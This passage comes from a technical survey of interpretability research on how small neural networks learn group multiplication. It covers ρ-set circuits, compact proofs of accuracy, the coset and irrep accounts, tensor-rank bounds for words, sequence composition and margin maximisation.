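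Wu and colleagues found the formula by looking for structure in the matrices that describe each neuron's weights. For the standard irrep of S5, these are 4 × 4 matrices with a rank of nearly one, so two vectors are enough to describe each matrix. One of the two vectors was almost the same for all the neurons of an irrep. The other vectors fell into tight clusters, and the irrep permuted the centres of the clusters.

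### A circuit for S3

Suppose p gives corners 1, 2 and 3 the values 1, 0 and −1. (With corner 1 at (1, 0), this p is roughly (1, 0.58).) For the neuron with u at corner i and v at corner j, left(a) is then the value of the object that a sends to i, and right(b) is minus the value of the object to which b sends j. For (12)(13), the nine pre-activations are:

| | v = corner 1 | v = corner 2 | v = corner 3 |
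|---|---|---|---|
| **u = corner 1** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **u = corner 2** | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **u = corner 3** | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The three zeros show that the product sends 1 to 3, 2 to 1 and 3 to 2. This is (132), the right answer. After the ReLU, three neurons are active. The neurons for "1 stays in place" and "2 stays in place" each output 1, and the neuron for "1 goes to 2" outputs 2.

The output weight is −1 for candidates that fit the neuron's description and ½ for the others, because the dot product of two corners is 1 if they are the same and −½ if they differ. The active outputs add up to 4, so a candidate that fits none of the three descriptions scores 2. Each description a candidate fits lowers its score by 1.5 times the corresponding neuron's output.

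| Candidate c | Active descriptions it fits | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (132) | none | 2 |
| (13) | "2 stays in place" | 0.5 |
| (23) | "1 stays in place" | 0.5 |
| e | "1 stays in place", "2 stays in place" | −1 |
| (123) | "1 goes to 2" | −1 |
| (12) | "1 goes to 2" | −1 |

### Symmetry in both inputs

Every other pair of inputs in S3 gives the same six scores, assigned to different candidates. To see why, start with the circuit's logit for a candidate c:

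logit(c) = −Σ uᵀρ(c)v × ReLU(uᵀρ(a)p − pᵀρ(b)v),

where the sum runs over all pairs (u, v). Now let u′ = ρ(a⁻¹)u and v′ = ρ(b)v. The irrep only permutes the ρ-set, so the pairs (u′, v′) are the original pairs in a different order, and summing over them gives the same total. In terms of the new vectors, the logit is

logit(c) = −Σ u′ᵀρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)v′ × ReLU(p·u′ − p·v′).

The three group elements now appear only in the combination a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. An S5 circuit therefore needs only 120 scores, one for each value of a⁻¹cb⁻¹, to fill the full table of 1.7 million logits. Wu and colleagues use the term bi-equivariance for the resulting symmetry, in which multiplying a on the left by g and b on the right by h moves the score of each candidate c to gch. The architecture doesn't enforce this symmetry, but trained networks approximate it.

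The formula also suggests why the right answer gets the highest score. When c = ab, the matrix in the middle disappears and each term contains the dot product of u′ and v′. Because of the minus sign, large dot products lower the score. But the dot product is largest when u′ = v′, where the ReLU is 0, so the largest ones don't lower the right answer's score. Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer reaches the maximum score for irreps like the standard one, whatever p is, but they do not prove this for every irrep.

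The right answer can reach the maximum score and still tie with another candidate. If p gave two objects the same value, a candidate that differed from the right answer only by swapping those two objects could score just as well. The circuit therefore needs a p that gives each object a different value.

The formula can explain why replacing the ReLU with an absolute value greatly reduced the loss, a result that Stander and colleagues found strange. Since ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, we can split the circuit's sum into an x/2 part and an |x|/2 part. The x/2 part is zero because the vectors in the ρ-set add up to zero. Only the |x|/2 part affects the logits, so replacing the ReLU with |x| doubles them. For a network that is already almost perfect, doubling the logits roughly squares the tiny probability of an error.

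### Where the two accounts meet

Each of a neuron's three lists of weights has the ρ-set form exactly when it has both of two previously reported properties: it belongs to a single irrep (Chughtai and colleagues), and it is constant on the cosets of a subgroup larger than {e} (Stander and colleagues).

One direction has a short proof. The function f(g) = pᵀρ(g)u is a weighted sum of the entries of ρ(g), so it belongs to one irrep. If h is in the stabiliser of u, then ρ(gh)u = ρ(g)u, so f(gh) = f(g), and f is constant on the left cosets of the stabiliser.

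For the other direction, suppose f is constant on the left cosets of a subgroup H.

1. Give each coset its own coordinate, and list the values of f on the cosets as a vector w. Group elements permute the cosets, and therefore the coordinates. To find f(g), start with the vector that has a 1 for H and 0 elsewhere, let g move it, and take the dot product with w.
2. This permutation of coordinates splits into irreps, so f splits into a sum with one part for each of them.
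3. If f belongs to a single irrep, all the other parts are zero. The remaining part has the form pᵀρ(g)u, where u is the shadow of the starting vector in that irrep's space.
4. The group permutes the shadows of the coordinate vectors just as it permutes the cosets, so they form a ρ-set.

For a single list of weights, the new description therefore adds nothing to the two old ones combined, but it does show how a neuron's left, right and output weights are linked, and how different neurons are linked. It also explains the constant that the network adds to each answer's logit, which the coset account leaves out. The neurons for the sign irrep leave an unwanted term that depends on the sign of c, and the constants cancel it.

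The reconciled explanation keeps the irreps and the cosets, but it has no step that multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b). Each neuron compares one number from a with one number from b. The combination of a, b and c appears only in the sum over all the neurons.

The scores also differ from those of the matrix algorithm. In the S3 example, the matrix algorithm gives all three swaps a score of 0, while the ρ-set circuit gives them 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Their average is still 0, and the character explains 80% of the variance in the circuit's scores. For an S5 circuit with five evenly spaced values, the character would explain 53%. Chughtai and colleagues attributed figures of 39% to 60% in three of their S5 networks to imperfect multiplication, but a ρ-set circuit working exactly as intended could produce a shortfall of that size.

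### How a compact proof works

Wu and colleagues, who include Jason Gross, tested their explanation with compact proofs, a method Gross and others introduced in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). That paper studied small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, and found that a more faithful explanation allows a tighter guarantee of the model's performance.

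A compact proof is a guarantee about a network's accuracy that takes less computation than testing every input. This reduction in computation has to come from the explanation of how the network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes the method as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of mechanistic explanations from any source.

The guarantee comes from a program called a verifier, which receives the network's weights and an explanation of them. Its result must never exceed the network's true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. For the ρ-set account, the explanation assigns an irrep, a ρ-set and the relevant vectors to each neuron. The verifier then works as follows:

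1. **Idealised network.** It builds a second network whose weights follow the ρ-set formula exactly.
2. **Margin.** It calculates how far the right answer's logit is above the highest wrong one in the idealised network. Because of the symmetry in both inputs, this margin is the same for every pair, so one pair is enough.
3. **Distance bound.** For each pair, it calculates a limit on how much the differences between the real and idealised weights could reduce that margin.
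4. **Count.** It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than the distance bound. The real network must get all of these right.

In the S3 example, the margin is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the weights guarantee that every real logit is within 0.6 of its idealised value, the right answer scores at least 1.4 and every wrong answer at most 1.1, so the prediction must be correct. If they guaranteed only that every logit is within 0.8, the right answer might score 1.2 and a wrong one 1.3. The verifier could not count that pair as correct, although the network might still get it right.

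Brute force calculates all 120 logits for each of the 14,400 pairs in S5. The verifier still calculates the neurons' outputs for each pair, but it uses a general inequality to bound the error in all 120 logits together. In theory, this makes its running time grow with the square of the group's size rather than the cube.

### Results for 100 networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and applied three verifiers to each:

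| Verifier | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| cosets | 0% | not given |

For ρ-sets, most networks received guarantees far from the average. About half the networks received a guarantee close to 100%, and most of the others received 0%. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks.

Wu and colleagues also inspected the weights directly and found that 55 networks fitted the theory. These networks had a mean guarantee of 91.7% and account for almost all of the overall average. About ten networks therefore passed the inspection but received guarantees below 95%.

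Further support comes from replacing all the weights with their idealised versions, which lowered the loss in every network that fitted the theory. The parts of the weights that the theory leaves out were therefore not helping these networks.

The threefold saving in time leaves out the time needed to find the explanation. An automated procedure found it, but the clustering step was fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran the procedure several times for each network and kept the result with the best guarantee. Choosing the best result could not make a guarantee false, because the verifier checks the explanation, but the full process takes longer than 0.75 seconds. Brute force takes only about two seconds here, so the value of the proofs lies in what they show about the explanation.

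The guarantees cover only accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of extending them to the loss, which also reflects how confident a network is, but neither gave a meaningful limit.

### Networks that depart from the theory

Two kinds of departure were common in the networks without a good guarantee.

In some networks, p varied from neuron to neuron. The change of variables fails for these networks because p still depends on the original pair (u, v) after the substitution. They had higher losses and larger weights than the others, which suggests that training had stopped at a poorer solution. Their p vectors still had some order, since they all lay in a single plane.

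The S5 network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely may also lack a shared p. If all the standard neurons shared one p, their left weights could span only four dimensions, but they spanned 16. The network could still be a sum of several ρ-set circuits, each with its own p.

Other networks had no neurons for some of the pairs (u, v), so the sum was incomplete. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as networks for modular addition approximate an integral. Missing pairs were more common in groups whose ρ-sets are large relative to the group. The share of networks that did not fit the theory for either reason was 45% for S5, 48% for S4 and 78% for A5. (The size of the smallest ρ-set also helps to predict which irreps a network learns.)

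All 100 S5 networks had neurons that belonged to single irreps and were constant on cosets, which was enough to count them as understood by the standards of the earlier studies. When Wu and colleagues tried and failed to prove guarantees, they discovered that many of the networks were not understood.

### Why a guarantee of 0% is weak evidence

A guarantee of 0% is true of every network, so it does not show how a particular one works. Wu and colleagues call such a guarantee vacuous, and they do not treat the coset account's 0% guarantees as a refutation of that account.

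One reason is that a verifier must assume the worst case for anything an explanation does not specify. In the "1 goes to 5" example, the neuron and its partner together output between 1 and 4 when the product is outside their coset. The coset account does not specify these values, so the verifier can rely only on the minimum, 1. The idealised coset networks had positive margins, but the distance bounds were larger. Removing the constants that the coset account ignores, and training new networks without them, did not help.

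Small errors also add up. If 128 neurons each differ slightly from their idealised versions, the errors will usually partly cancel, but a proof must allow for the case in which they all push the output towards the same wrong answer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* identifies the build-up of these patternless errors as a key obstacle, and suggests replacing strict guarantees with estimates for typical cases.

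Researchers also have some freedom in how they turn an informal explanation into a verifier. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions for the coset account may have been stricter than necessary, so someone else might get a better guarantee from the same account. A high guarantee, however, holds regardless of how the researchers arrived at it.

### The coset tests on a network without cosets

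Stander and colleagues supported the coset account by changing their S5 networks and checking the effects against the account's predictions. Wu and colleagues later made the same changes to 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53, where no neuron can usefully track exact cosets because 53 is prime.

| Change | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 | Accuracy, S5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.55% | 99.99% |
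| swap the left and right embeddings | 3.85% | 1% |
| reverse the sign of one side | 0% | 0% |
| reverse both signs | 99.69% | 100% |
| replace the ReLU with an absolute value | 99.88% | 100% |
| add noise with mean 1 | 49.8% | 88% |
| add noise with mean −1 | 83.2% | 98% |

Every change had an effect in the same direction as in S5. Swapping the two embeddings did almost as much damage as in S5, even though the order of the inputs doesn't matter in addition and the embeddings therefore don't need to hold different information. The separate weights for each side are enough to explain the damage.

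The coset account therefore passed tests that other accounts would also have passed.

McCracken and colleagues find approximate cosets in networks trained on a prime modulus, so they would dispute that these networks do without cosets. They argue that this finding makes cyclic and permutation groups two cases of one algorithm, the approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The abstract of a talk, *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks*, also presents that algorithm as the common basis of the seemingly conflicting circuits. Wu and colleagues instead treat modular addition as using a different algorithm, which needs a single sum over phases rather than a sum over pairs of vectors.

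The disagreement is partly about how much detail an algorithm has to specify. A list of approximate cosets shows which answers a neuron favours but does not determine its weights. A compact proof based on such a list would probably face the same difficulty as one based on exact cosets.

### Two groups with the same characters

The June 2026 LessWrong study that compared full matrices with their traces also looked for cosets. It enlarges an earlier experiment on two groups that share a character table but have different subgroups. Stefanou's *Irreducible representations versus cosets* describes the original, which used the dihedral group of order 104 (the symmetries of a 52-sided polygon) and the dicyclic group of the same order. The experiment is a newcomer's first interpretability project, and its main measurements are correlational, so it deserves much less weight than the compact proofs.

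The dihedral group has 53 subgroups of order two, while the dicyclic group has only one. Their irreps also differ in a way that characters do not show. All 25 of the dihedral group's two-dimensional irreps can be written with real entries, but 13 of the dicyclic group's are quaternionic, so they need complex entries even though their traces are real.

Stefanou looked for cosets by training a simple classifier to predict, from the network's activations, which coset of a normal subgroup contained the product. It often reached 100% accuracy, but a classifier that used only the irreps in which the network's embedding was concentrated did at least as well on average. In the original 27 matched runs, the classifier trained on activations was less accurate than this reference by 5.5 percentage points for the dihedral group and 4.4 for the dicyclic group. An enlarged set of 105 matched runs also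 showed no advantage for cosets.

This result is evidence against the idea that a network tracks cosets separately from its irreps, but not against ρ-sets. A ρ-set neuron's coset information lies entirely within its irrep, so one would expect cosets to add nothing. The test also covered only normal subgroups, while the coset account of S5 depends mainly on subgroups that are not normal. The result is therefore compatible with McCracken and colleagues' finding that neurons in dihedral networks concentrate on cosets or approximate cosets.

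The comparison of full matrices with their traces gave different results in 27 and 105 runs. With 27 matched runs, the groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.25), and Stefanou called this "a real null, not an underpowered one". With 105 runs, the difference was significant (p = 0.0019), but in the opposite direction to what Stefanou had expected. An advantage for the full matrices is not evidence of matrix multiplication, because in the S3 circuit above the full matrices explain all of the variance and the traces only 80%, even though the circuit never multiplies two matrices.

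The two groups differed most clearly in training. In the enlarged version, 129 of 138 runs generalised on the dihedral group and 112 of 138 on the dicyclic group, where generalisation also took about twice as long. The matrix and coset accounts do not predict this difference because both describe trained networks. Wu and colleagues' brief look at quaternionic irreps suggests that these irreps need a more complicated circuit, because the matrices describing each neuron had a rank of about four instead of one. That might make the dicyclic group harder to learn, but the gap may also depend on network size. In a preliminary test of transformers four times as wide, with only four runs per group, the dicyclic group took about as long as the dihedral group.

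## How do networks learn longer expressions and sequences of elements?

The circuits described so far compute a single product, ab. Networks can also learn longer expressions in a and b, such as aba⁻¹, and the products of sequences of elements. One hidden layer is enough for either task, but the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Deeper networks can avoid this growth by composing two elements at a time.

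### Words

A word is an expression in a, b and their inverses, such as a²b or aba⁻¹. For a given group, each word has a table that gives its value for every pair of elements a and b. These tables can be more repetitive than a multiplication table. In S3, a² is the identity e when a is e or any of the three swaps, so four of the six rows in the table for a²b are identical.

In *Learning words in groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler trained networks with one hidden layer on parts of such tables for D8 (16 elements), S4 (24 elements) and M5(2), a non-commutative group of 32 elements. The table shows the median result of 20 runs for each setting, where "long" stands for the word aba⁻¹ba²b³ab⁻¹.

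| Group | Word | Neurons | Activation | Share of table used in training | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D8 | a²b | 48 | ReLU | 80% | 92.3% |
| D8 | long | 32 | square | 60% | 100% |
| D8 | long | 48 | sigmoid | 70% | 100% |
| S4 | aba | 64 | square | 70% | 98.0% |
| S4 | a²b | 196 | sigmoid | 80% | 98.3% |
| M5(2) | a²b | 64 | square | 50% | 100% |
| M5(2) | aba | 64 | ReLU | 70% | 100% |
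| M5(2) | long | 64 | ReLU | 50% | 99.6% |

At least one run in every setting reached 100% accuracy, and grokking was common. However, the tests were small. The 92.3% for D8, for example, means 48 correct answers out of 52.

A long word can also be easy to learn. In D8, the long word always equals a³, with an extra half-turn if b is a rotation by an odd number of eighths of a turn. Its table therefore has only two different columns, and most held-out cells have copies among the training cells.

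### A table of zeros and ones

To explain how narrow networks can learn words, Shutman and colleagues rewrite the task as a three-way table, or tensor. Its entry for a, b and c is 1 if c is the right answer for a and b, and 0 otherwise. For the word ab in S3, 36 of the tensor's 216 entries are 1.

The simplest tensors have the form x(a)y(b)z(c), where x, y and z are lists of numbers. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of these simple tensors that add up to it. One simple tensor for each cell of the original table is always enough, so the tensor for S3 has rank at most 36.

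The rank is easy to relate to a network whose neurons multiply left(a) by right(b), instead of adding them and applying a ReLU. Each neuron then adds

left(a) × right(b) × output weight(c)

to the logit for c, which is one simple tensor. With m neurons, such a network can produce exactly the tensors of rank m or less. Shutman and colleagues call it the Hadamard model. Two neurons that square their pre-activations can replace one of its neurons, by the same difference of squares as in modular addition.

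A low rank therefore means that a narrow network can fit the whole table. Shutman and colleagues think this is probably necessary for a network of limited width to generalise, but it does not explain why training finds such a solution.

### Which irreps can appear together

Each of a neuron's three lists of weights can contain parts from any irrep, so for S3 there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Fusion rules exclude most of them.

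A fusion rule states which irreps appear when we multiply the matrix entries of two irreps, both evaluated at the same group element. The rules for S3 are:

| | trivial | sign | standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **trivial** | trivial | sign | standard |
| **sign** | sign | trivial | standard |
| **standard** | standard | standard | trivial, sign, standard |

For example, the sign character times itself is 1 everywhere, which is the character of the trivial irrep. For the last cell of the table, squaring the standard character gives 4 at e, 1 at the 3-cycles and 0 at the swaps, which is the sum of all three characters.

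For plain multiplication, ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b), so every term in an entry of ρ(ab) contains one entry of ρ(a) and one of ρ(b). The left, right and output weights must then all belong to the same irrep, which leaves three of the 27 combinations of irreps.

For a²b, the matrix is ρ(a)ρ(a)ρ(b), so each term contains two entries of ρ(a). The right irrep must still match the output irrep ρ, but the left one can be any irrep that appears in ρ ⊗ ρ. If the output irrep is trivial or sign, the left one must be trivial. If it is standard, the left one can be trivial, sign or standard, which makes five combinations in total. The rule depends only on how often each letter occurs, so aba has the same five combinations.

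### Nine products for S3

The three combinations for ab give an exact formula for the tensor of S3:

T(a, b, c) = ⅙ [1 + sign(abc⁻¹) + 2χ(abc⁻¹)],

where χ is the standard character. If c = ab, the bracket is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. If abc⁻¹ is a three-way cycle it is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, and if abc⁻¹ is a swap it is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

The constant term needs one neuron. The sign term also needs only one, because sign(abc⁻¹) = sign(a) × sign(b) × sign(c). The standard term is the trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), so it requires the product of two 2 × 2 matrices. The usual method takes eight multiplications, but Strassen's takes only seven. If ρ(a) has entries x₁₁, x₁₂, x₂₁, x₂₂ and ρ(b) has entries y₁₁, y₁₂, y₂₁, y₂₂, the seven products are:

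- p₁ = (x₁₁ + x₂₂)(y₁₁ + y₂₂)
- p₂ = (x₂₁ + x₂₂)y₁₁
- p₃ = x₁₁(y₁₂ − y₂₂)
- p₄ = x₂₂(y₂₁ − y₁₁)
- p₅ = (x₁₁ + x₁₂)y₂₂
- p₆ = (x₂₁ − x₁₁)(y₁₁ + y₁₂)
- p₇ = (x₁₂ − x₂₂)(y₂₁ + y₂₂)

The top row of ρ(ab) then has entries p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇ and p₃ + p₅, and the bottom row has entries p₂ + p₄ and p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆. Each of the seven products multiplies a number that depends only on a by a number that depends only on b, so it takes one neuron. The rank for S3 is therefore at most 1 + 1 + 7 = 9, compared with 36 for storing each cell separately.

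The same nine neurons can compute a²b if each left weight for a is replaced by the left weight for a².

### What training found

Shutman and colleagues trained Hadamard networks on complete tables to see whether they would find such economical solutions. They first confined the networks' weights to one irrep. Once the number of neurons reached the theoretical bound, at least one of 20 to 100 runs fitted that irrep's part of the tensor almost exactly. For a real two-dimensional irrep the bound is seven neurons, so training can find a method as economical as Strassen's, though this result doesn't show that it usually does.

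In unrestricted networks, the irreps have to share the neurons. The irreps of S4 have dimensions 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. There is a known way to multiply 3 × 3 matrices with 23 products, so 1 + 1 + 7 + 23 + 23 = 55 neurons are enough for an exact fit. These are the median results of 20 runs:

| Neurons | Accuracy | Loss | Neurons for the 2-dimensional irrep | Neurons for the two 3-dimensional irreps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
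| 24 | 99.0% | 0.023 | 5 | 9 and 10 |
| 32 | 100% | 0.016 | 6 | 12 and 11 |
| 55 | 100% | 0.002 | 8 | 23 and 22 |
| 64 | 100% | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 | 27 and 26 |

With 55 neurons, the two-dimensional irrep typically received one more than it needed, which left a three-dimensional irrep one short. Adding a few spare neurons fixed this. The networks already got every answer right with 32 neurons, because an approximation of the tensor is enough to make the correct logit the highest.

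For other words, Shutman and colleagues bound the rank by sorting the allowed combinations of irreps into boxes. Each box consists of a set of left irreps, a set of right irreps and a set of output irreps. They add up the dimensions of the irrep subspaces in each set, and the product of the two smallest totals is the most neurons the box needs. For a²b in S3, one box has the trivial irrep on the left and the trivial and sign irreps on the right and in the output. Its totals are 1, 2 and 2, so it needs at most two neurons. The other box has all three irreps on the left and the standard irrep on the right and in the output. Its totals are 6, 4 and 4, so it needs at most 16. Adding the two boxes gives a bound of 18.

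The best bounds for the larger groups are:

| | D8 | S4 | M5(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one neuron per cell | 256 | 576 | 1,024 |
| a²b or aba | 52 | 342 | 152 |
| long word | 40 | about 450 | 48 |

Hadamard networks with 32 neurons for D8 and 64 for the other two groups reached 100% accuracy on all three words, with losses below 10⁻⁶. These counts are below the bound except for the long word on M5(2), so the bounds are far from tight. The bound for a²b is loose because a network for ab can be reused, as in S3, where nine neurons are enough although the boxes allow for 18.

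The boxes were better at predicting which irreps appeared together. In eight of the nine cases, the irreps in each neuron's weights fitted into a box from a minimal set, meaning a set from which no box can be removed. The exception was the long word on S4. Shutman and colleagues suspect that its true rank is much lower than the bound, or that very good low-rank approximations exist.

Shutman and colleagues found the same kind of solution when they trained Hadamard networks on only part of the table. ReLU networks had similar but noisier blocks of irreps in their weights, and they describe that evidence as preliminary. Their results also don't show that the ReLU networks for S5 multiply matrices, because a ReLU network can use another method, as the ρ-set circuits show. A Hadamard network that fits an irrep's part of the tensor exactly has to multiply the irrep's matrices, because that part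 is equivalent to the multiplication.

### Sequences, one irrep at a time

In sequential group composition, a network receives k elements, g₁ to gₖ, and predicts their product g₁g₂…gₖ. The number of possible inputs grows quickly with k. S5 has 14,400 pairs of elements and more than 1.7 million sequences of three.

Marchetti and colleagues analyse how a network with one hidden layer learns this task. They encode the elements as shuffled copies of one list of numbers, of which one-hot encoding is a special case. They prove that the network learns one irrep at a time, always choosing the remaining irrep with the highest value of

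s^(k+1) / (Cn)^((k−1)/2).

Here n is the irrep's dimension and s measures how strongly the encoding contains that irrep. C is 1 for real irreps and 2 for the others. The loss stays almost flat while neurons align with the next irrep, then drops sharply as those neurons grow in magnitude.

With one-hot encoding, s is the same for every irrep, so the network learns low-dimensional irreps first. For S3, the sign irrep has a value of 1 at every sequence length, while the standard irrep's value falls from 0.71 for two elements to 0.25 for five. A different encoding can reverse the order. For two elements, the network learns the standard irrep first if the encoding contains it at least 13% more strongly than the sign irrep.

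Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on S3 with sequences of two to five elements. The networks learned the sign irrep first, and the delay before they learned the standard irrep grew with sequence length. However, the researchers also changed the size of the initial weights and, for sequences longer than two, the learning rate, so sequence length may not account for all of the growth.

The proof applies to training on all sequences, starting from vanishingly small weights, with a polynomial in place of the ReLU. It also assumes that neurons stay with an irrep once they have started to learn it. In experiments, this was approximately true when the initial weights were small.

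### Why one layer needs so many neurons

To combine k elements in one layer, the network has to multiply k numbers, one from each element. For three numbers, this takes four cubes:

24xyz = (x + y + z)³ − (x + y − z)³ − (x − y + z)³ − (−x + y + z)³

Each cube corresponds to one neuron, which adds its inputs and raises the sum to the third power. In general, k numbers can be multiplied with 2^(k−1) neurons that each raise their sum to the kth power. A theorem about sums of powers shows that fewer neurons are not enough, so the required number doubles with every extra element.

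A full solution needs many of these products. Marchetti and colleagues prove that (k + 1) × 2^k × Σ n^(k+1) neurons are enough to compose k elements, where n is the dimension of each irrep and the sum runs over the non-trivial irreps, counting each pair of complex conjugates once. For S3, this gives 108 neurons for two elements and 12,480 for five.

The experiments covered 2,205 networks trained on cyclic groups of 2 to 22 elements, with 18 to 378 neurons and sequences of two to six elements. The width needed for a near-perfect fit grew roughly as the theory predicted. Somewhat narrower networks often found good partial solutions, but their training tended to be unstable.

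### How associativity helps

Associativity lets a network compose a sequence in small steps. Take (12)(13)(12)(13) in S3. Working from the left, (12)(13) = (132), then (132)(12) = (23), and finally (23)(13) = (123). We can also split the sequence into two pairs. Each pair equals (132), and (132)(132) = (123). Either way, we can forget two elements once we know their product, because the rest of the calculation depends on them only through that product.

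Marchetti and colleagues construct two kinds of network for composing a sequence of k elements, both built from a network that composes two. A recurrent network, which applies the same weights at every step, can feed each product back in as the left element of the next pair. It needs k − 1 compositions, but no extra neurons for longer sequences. A network with several hidden layers can compose neighbouring pairs at the same time, then pairs of the results, and so on. This takes log₂ k layers if k is a power of two.

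For S3, the formula above and these constructions give the following sizes. They are sufficient, but smaller networks may also work.

| Elements | Neurons in a single hidden layer | Recurrent network | Network of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 108 | 108 neurons, 1 composition | 108 neurons, 1 layer |
| 4 | 2,640 | 108 neurons, 3 compositions | 216 neurons in the widest layer, 2 layers |
| 8 | 1,181,952 | 108 neurons, 7 compositions | 432 neurons in the widest layer, 3 layers |

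The constructions show that efficient solutions exist, but not that training finds them. Marchetti and colleagues provide some evidence that it can in recurrent networks. They trained these networks on groups whose elements are pairs of clock-face numbers, and the networks learned irreps one at a time. The weights that carry information from one step to the next mostly kept different irreps separate, as in the construction.

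### Evidence from trained sequence models

Transformers provide better evidence that training can lead to composition in pairs. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained transformers on sequences of 100 elements from S3 or S5. The networks had to give the running product after every element, so they received much more guidance than a network told only the final product.

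Li and colleagues describe a method in which each position holds the product of the last two elements after one layer, the last four after two layers and the last eight after three, so seven layers are enough for 100 elements. To test whether a network uses this method, they ran it on two sequences that differed only in the first element. They copied the internal activations for the start of one sequence into the run on the other, and measured how much this changed the final answer. With each additional layer, they could leave out a much longer stretch at the start without affecting the answer, as the method predicts. The number of running products that a simple classifier could read from the activations also grew roughly exponentially with depth.

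Some of the networks used a variant that finds the sign of the product in the early layers and works out the rest in pairs. Li and colleagues caution that a network using one of these methods would pass their tests, but that passing does not prove the network uses it.

A fixed number of layers is enough to compose sequences of any length in S3. Each element of S3 is a rotation of the triangle, with or without a flip, and a flip reverses the direction of every rotation to its right in the product. A network can count the flips to the left of each rotation to find its sign, then add the signed rotations modulo 3. But Li and colleagues found no evidence of such a shortcut, even in the networks trained on S3.

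No such shortcut is known for S5. It would require a solvable group, meaning one that can be broken down in stages into commutative groups. S3 is solvable because it can be split into the rotations and a choice between flip and no flip, but S5 is not solvable. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) cites a 1989 theorem by David Barrington, which implies that composing sequences in S5 is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of simple gates can solve with a depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Most researchers expect that circuits of fixed depth cannot solve all of these problems.

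*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) compared recurrent networks with transformers in more than 200,000 training runs. Most of the tests used modular addition of up to 30 numbers. When the networks were trained with only the final sum as the target, six-layer transformers learned little beyond the smallest tasks, while single-layer recurrent networks learned tasks with larger moduli and longer sequences from orders of magnitude fewer examples.

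One recurrent design multiplies its internal state by a matrix that depends on the current element. It could therefore compose a sequence by storing a representation of the group, but its success does not show that it does so.

Transformers did much better when they had to write out every partial sum after reading the whole sequence than when they had to give each one as soon as they read the corresponding number. For sequences of up to 20 numbers modulo 5, they needed about 1,700 examples with the first method and about two million with the second. Writing the sums afterwards meant they could refer back to their own earlier results, much as a recurrent network uses its previous state.

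Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested whether training on sequences of one length helps with other lengths. It helped recurrent networks, which apply the same step at every position. It barely helped transformers, and training on several lengths sometimes made them worse.

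## Why does training find this structure?

Many different sets of weights give the right answer in every cell of a multiplication table, but trained networks tend to have neurons that each use a single irrep. Researchers have explained this by showing that, among finished networks, irreps give the widest margin between right and wrong answers, by following the weights during training, and by estimating how many training examples the irreps need. All three explanations concern networks with one hidden layer, and their main theorems replace the ReLU with a square.

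### The widest margin

A network's margin on the whole table is the smallest gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong logit, taken over all pairs of inputs. If the neurons square their pre-activations, doubling every weight multiplies all the logits by eight, so margins can be compared fairly only between networks whose weights have the same total size.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, worked out which networks have the widest margin for their size. This is relevant to training because of an earlier theorem, which says that when the penalty on large weights is very small, the weights with the lowest penalised loss have close to the widest possible margin.

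Their result for groups covers networks that square their pre-activations, on the complete table of a group G whose irreps are all real. All the sums below run over the non-trivial irreps, and d is an irrep's dimension. The network needs at least 2 Σ d³ neurons, and the sum Σ d^1.5 χ(g) must be negative for every element g other than e. The widest margin is then

2 / (3 √(3|G|) × Σ d^2.5),

and every network that reaches it has two properties:

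- Each neuron's left, right and output weights all belong to one non-trivial irrep.
- Every non-trivial irrep has at least one neuron.

S3 meets the condition on the characters, with sums of −1.83 for the three-way cycles and −1 for the swaps. S5 also meets it, but only narrowly for the five-way cycles (−0.30). For groups that don't meet it, Morwani and colleagues describe an extended version in which each neuron still uses one irrep but the network may leave some irreps out.

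A neuron contributes most to the margin, averaged over the whole table, when it uses only one irrep. Squaring left(a) + right(b) gives two terms that each depend on one input, and these cancel in the average. The remaining term is the product of the left, right and output weights. Its average is a sum of separate contributions from each irrep, because matrix entries from different irreps are uncorrelated. If an irrep has a share s of the squared weight in each of the three lists, its contribution is proportional to s^1.5. A neuron divided evenly between two equally useful irreps therefore contributes 2 × 0.5^1.5 ≈ 0.71 times as much as it would with one.

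The highest wrong logit complicates the proof because it depends on all the neurons together. Morwani and colleagues replace it with a weighted average of the wrong logits. If all five wrong answers in S3 have equal weight, the best neurons are all sign neurons, which can't distinguish the right answer from the two wrong answers with the same sign. Raising the weights of those two to 0.275 and lowering the other three to 0.150 makes sign neurons and standard neurons equally good.

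The neurons can then be combined so that the logit for c is proportional to Σ d χ(abc⁻¹). In S3 this sum is 5 for the right answer and −1 for every wrong answer. Since the wrong answers all have the same logit, their weighted average equals their maximum, so this network also has the widest margin in the original sense. The wrong answers can only tie if the network uses every non-trivial irrep.

In experiments on S5, networks with squared activations approached the predicted margin, and each neuron came to use one irrep. ReLU networks matched the theory less closely. For addition modulo 71 with ordinary weight decay, a ReLU neuron's main frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the power in its input weights, compared with almost 100% for the squared activation.

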